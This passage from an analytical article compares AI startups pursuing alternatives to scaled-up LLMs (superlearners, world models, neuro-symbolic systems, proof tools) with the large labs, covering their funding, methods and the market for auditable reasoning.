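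Ineffable's system needs settings that reward good actions and penalise bad ones, and Lightspeed says it will learn in "engineering environments". A simulator can show whether a bridge design would stand up, but not how a court will read a contract. Metis could start from the documents that lawyers and doctors already use, but it would also learn the mistakes in them.

They also promise different things. If the superlearner works as Silver's earlier programs did, its knowledge will be in its weights rather than in a readable record, so Ineffable is not an obvious rival for customers who need an audit trail. It competes more directly in engineering and robotics, where a customer may care more about whether the machine works. If Ineffable did well there without any readable record, Graepel's belief that systems like his could replace all existing AI would look much less plausible, though his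 narrower case for medicine and law would be unaffected.

### Other newcomers

Emulate, a British company that former Google DeepMind researchers founded in August 2026, focuses on world models, which learn to predict how the physical world behaves. One founder, Jack Parker-Holder, was a principal researcher on Genie 3, which turns a text description into a 3D world that users can explore. Robots could train in such worlds, so Emulate may compete with Metis in robotics.

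Dina reports that Emulate was in advanced talks in September to raise up to $700 million in a round led by Index Ventures and Lightspeed. The Financial Times put its value before the investment at $3.7 billion, while Bloomberg reported that it was seeking $3 billion. The terms were still open, and there seems to have been no reliable report by early December that the round had closed. Yann LeCun's AMI Labs, which also works on world models, completed a $1.03 billion round in March.

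Lightspeed and Index had both already invested in Ineffable. Within a few months, they backed one company building a superlearner and another building world models, so they seem to be diversifying more than acting on a firm view about what will replace LLMs.

UnlikelyAI is closer to Metis in method, because it also builds neuro-symbolic systems. Its founder, William Tunstall-Pedoe, earlier created Evi, a question-answering program that Amazon bought and used in developing Alexa. UnlikelyAI raised $20m in 2023, so investors were funding neuro-symbolic AI well before Metis appeared, though with much less money than they now put into superlearners.

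The London company Sequent has a narrower aim. Its tool, Alan, searches for mathematical proofs that software obeys its safety rules. The company has raised $2.2m from backers including Metaplanet, Jaan Tallinn's investment firm, according to *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent* (Dina, 2026). Sequent works on questions that a proof can settle, so it avoids most of the trouble Metis will have with medical papers. But Anthropic's Claude can already write such proofs, so a large lab could become a direct competitor.

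| Company | Method | Money | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metis Reasoning | Explicit knowledge record, separate judgment system, neural networks for language and images | Talks reported at launch; no amount or investor known | Prototype; external testing due by late April 2027 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Reinforcement learning from the system's own experience | Completed: $1.1 billion seed round, April 2026 | In research |
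| Emulate | World models | Talks in September 2026: up to $700m | In research |
| UnlikelyAI | Neuro-symbolic AI | Completed: $20m seed round, 2023 | Neuro-symbolic platform for businesses |
| Sequent | Proofs that code obeys its safety rules | Completed: $2.2m round, reported November 2026 | Alan, a proof-finding tool |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Scaled-up LLMs with search, code and proof checkers | Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in one quarter | On sale worldwide |

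The Anthropic figure comes from Epoch AI's *Our latest work* and covers the third quarter of 2026. It works out at more than $100m a day, so Ineffable's record seed round would pay for about ten days of Anthropic's computing. No startup in the table can outspend the large labs, so each needs a method that requires much less computing, or customers whom the large labs serve badly.

### Whether the large labs have left an opening

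Graepel told Butcher the labs are so committed to scaling that "a lot of other research is falling by the wayside."

This argument has some merit. Silver and the founders of Emulate left one of the richest laboratories in the world to work on methods other than scaling up LLMs. Anthropic spent $433m on computing in 2023 and now spends close to $40 billion a year. A company that spends that much on LLMs has a strong incentive to improve them rather than replace them. Hospitals and law firms that need a true audit trail might also be too small a market to change such a company's plans.

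But researchers leave for many reasons, including the sums investors now offer. The labs also haven't abandoned the alternatives. Google DeepMind built the hybrid systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, and Google owns part of Ineffable, so it stands to gain if Silver is right.

The labs are even making explicit reasoning easier to read. In November 2026 Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. At five seconds a line, the first version would take about 13 working years to read, and the second less than three working weeks. Mathematical proofs are the easiest case, but shortening this one is still work on an audit trail, the kind of research Graepel says Anthropic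 is neglecting.

*Breaking Through AI’s Trust Ceiling*, by williamtp (apparently Tunstall-Pedoe), counters that giving an LLM exact tools doesn't make the whole system exact. A database returns exactly what the query requests, but the LLM often writes the query badly and can misreport good data in its answer. If that's right, the labs can't get a trustworthy audit trail just by attaching a database and a proof checker, and the opening is real.

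UnlikelyAI has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning is sound. The same reasoning applies in part to Metis, whose neural networks will have to interpret the customer's question and read the documents. The two approaches differ in how much they leave to the neural network, and only tests such as editing the facts behind an answer can show whether that difference matters.

The labs don't have to match Metis to take its potential customers. A bank that already pays for an LLM may settle for one that follows nearly every edit if the alternative is a new contract with a company of 12 people. Metis needs customers who require every edit to be followed, and it needs to reach them soon. If prices keep falling at Epoch AI's rate, an LLM's answers will cost less than a third of their October 2026 price by late April 2027, the latest date Graepel has given for outsiders to start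 testing his system.
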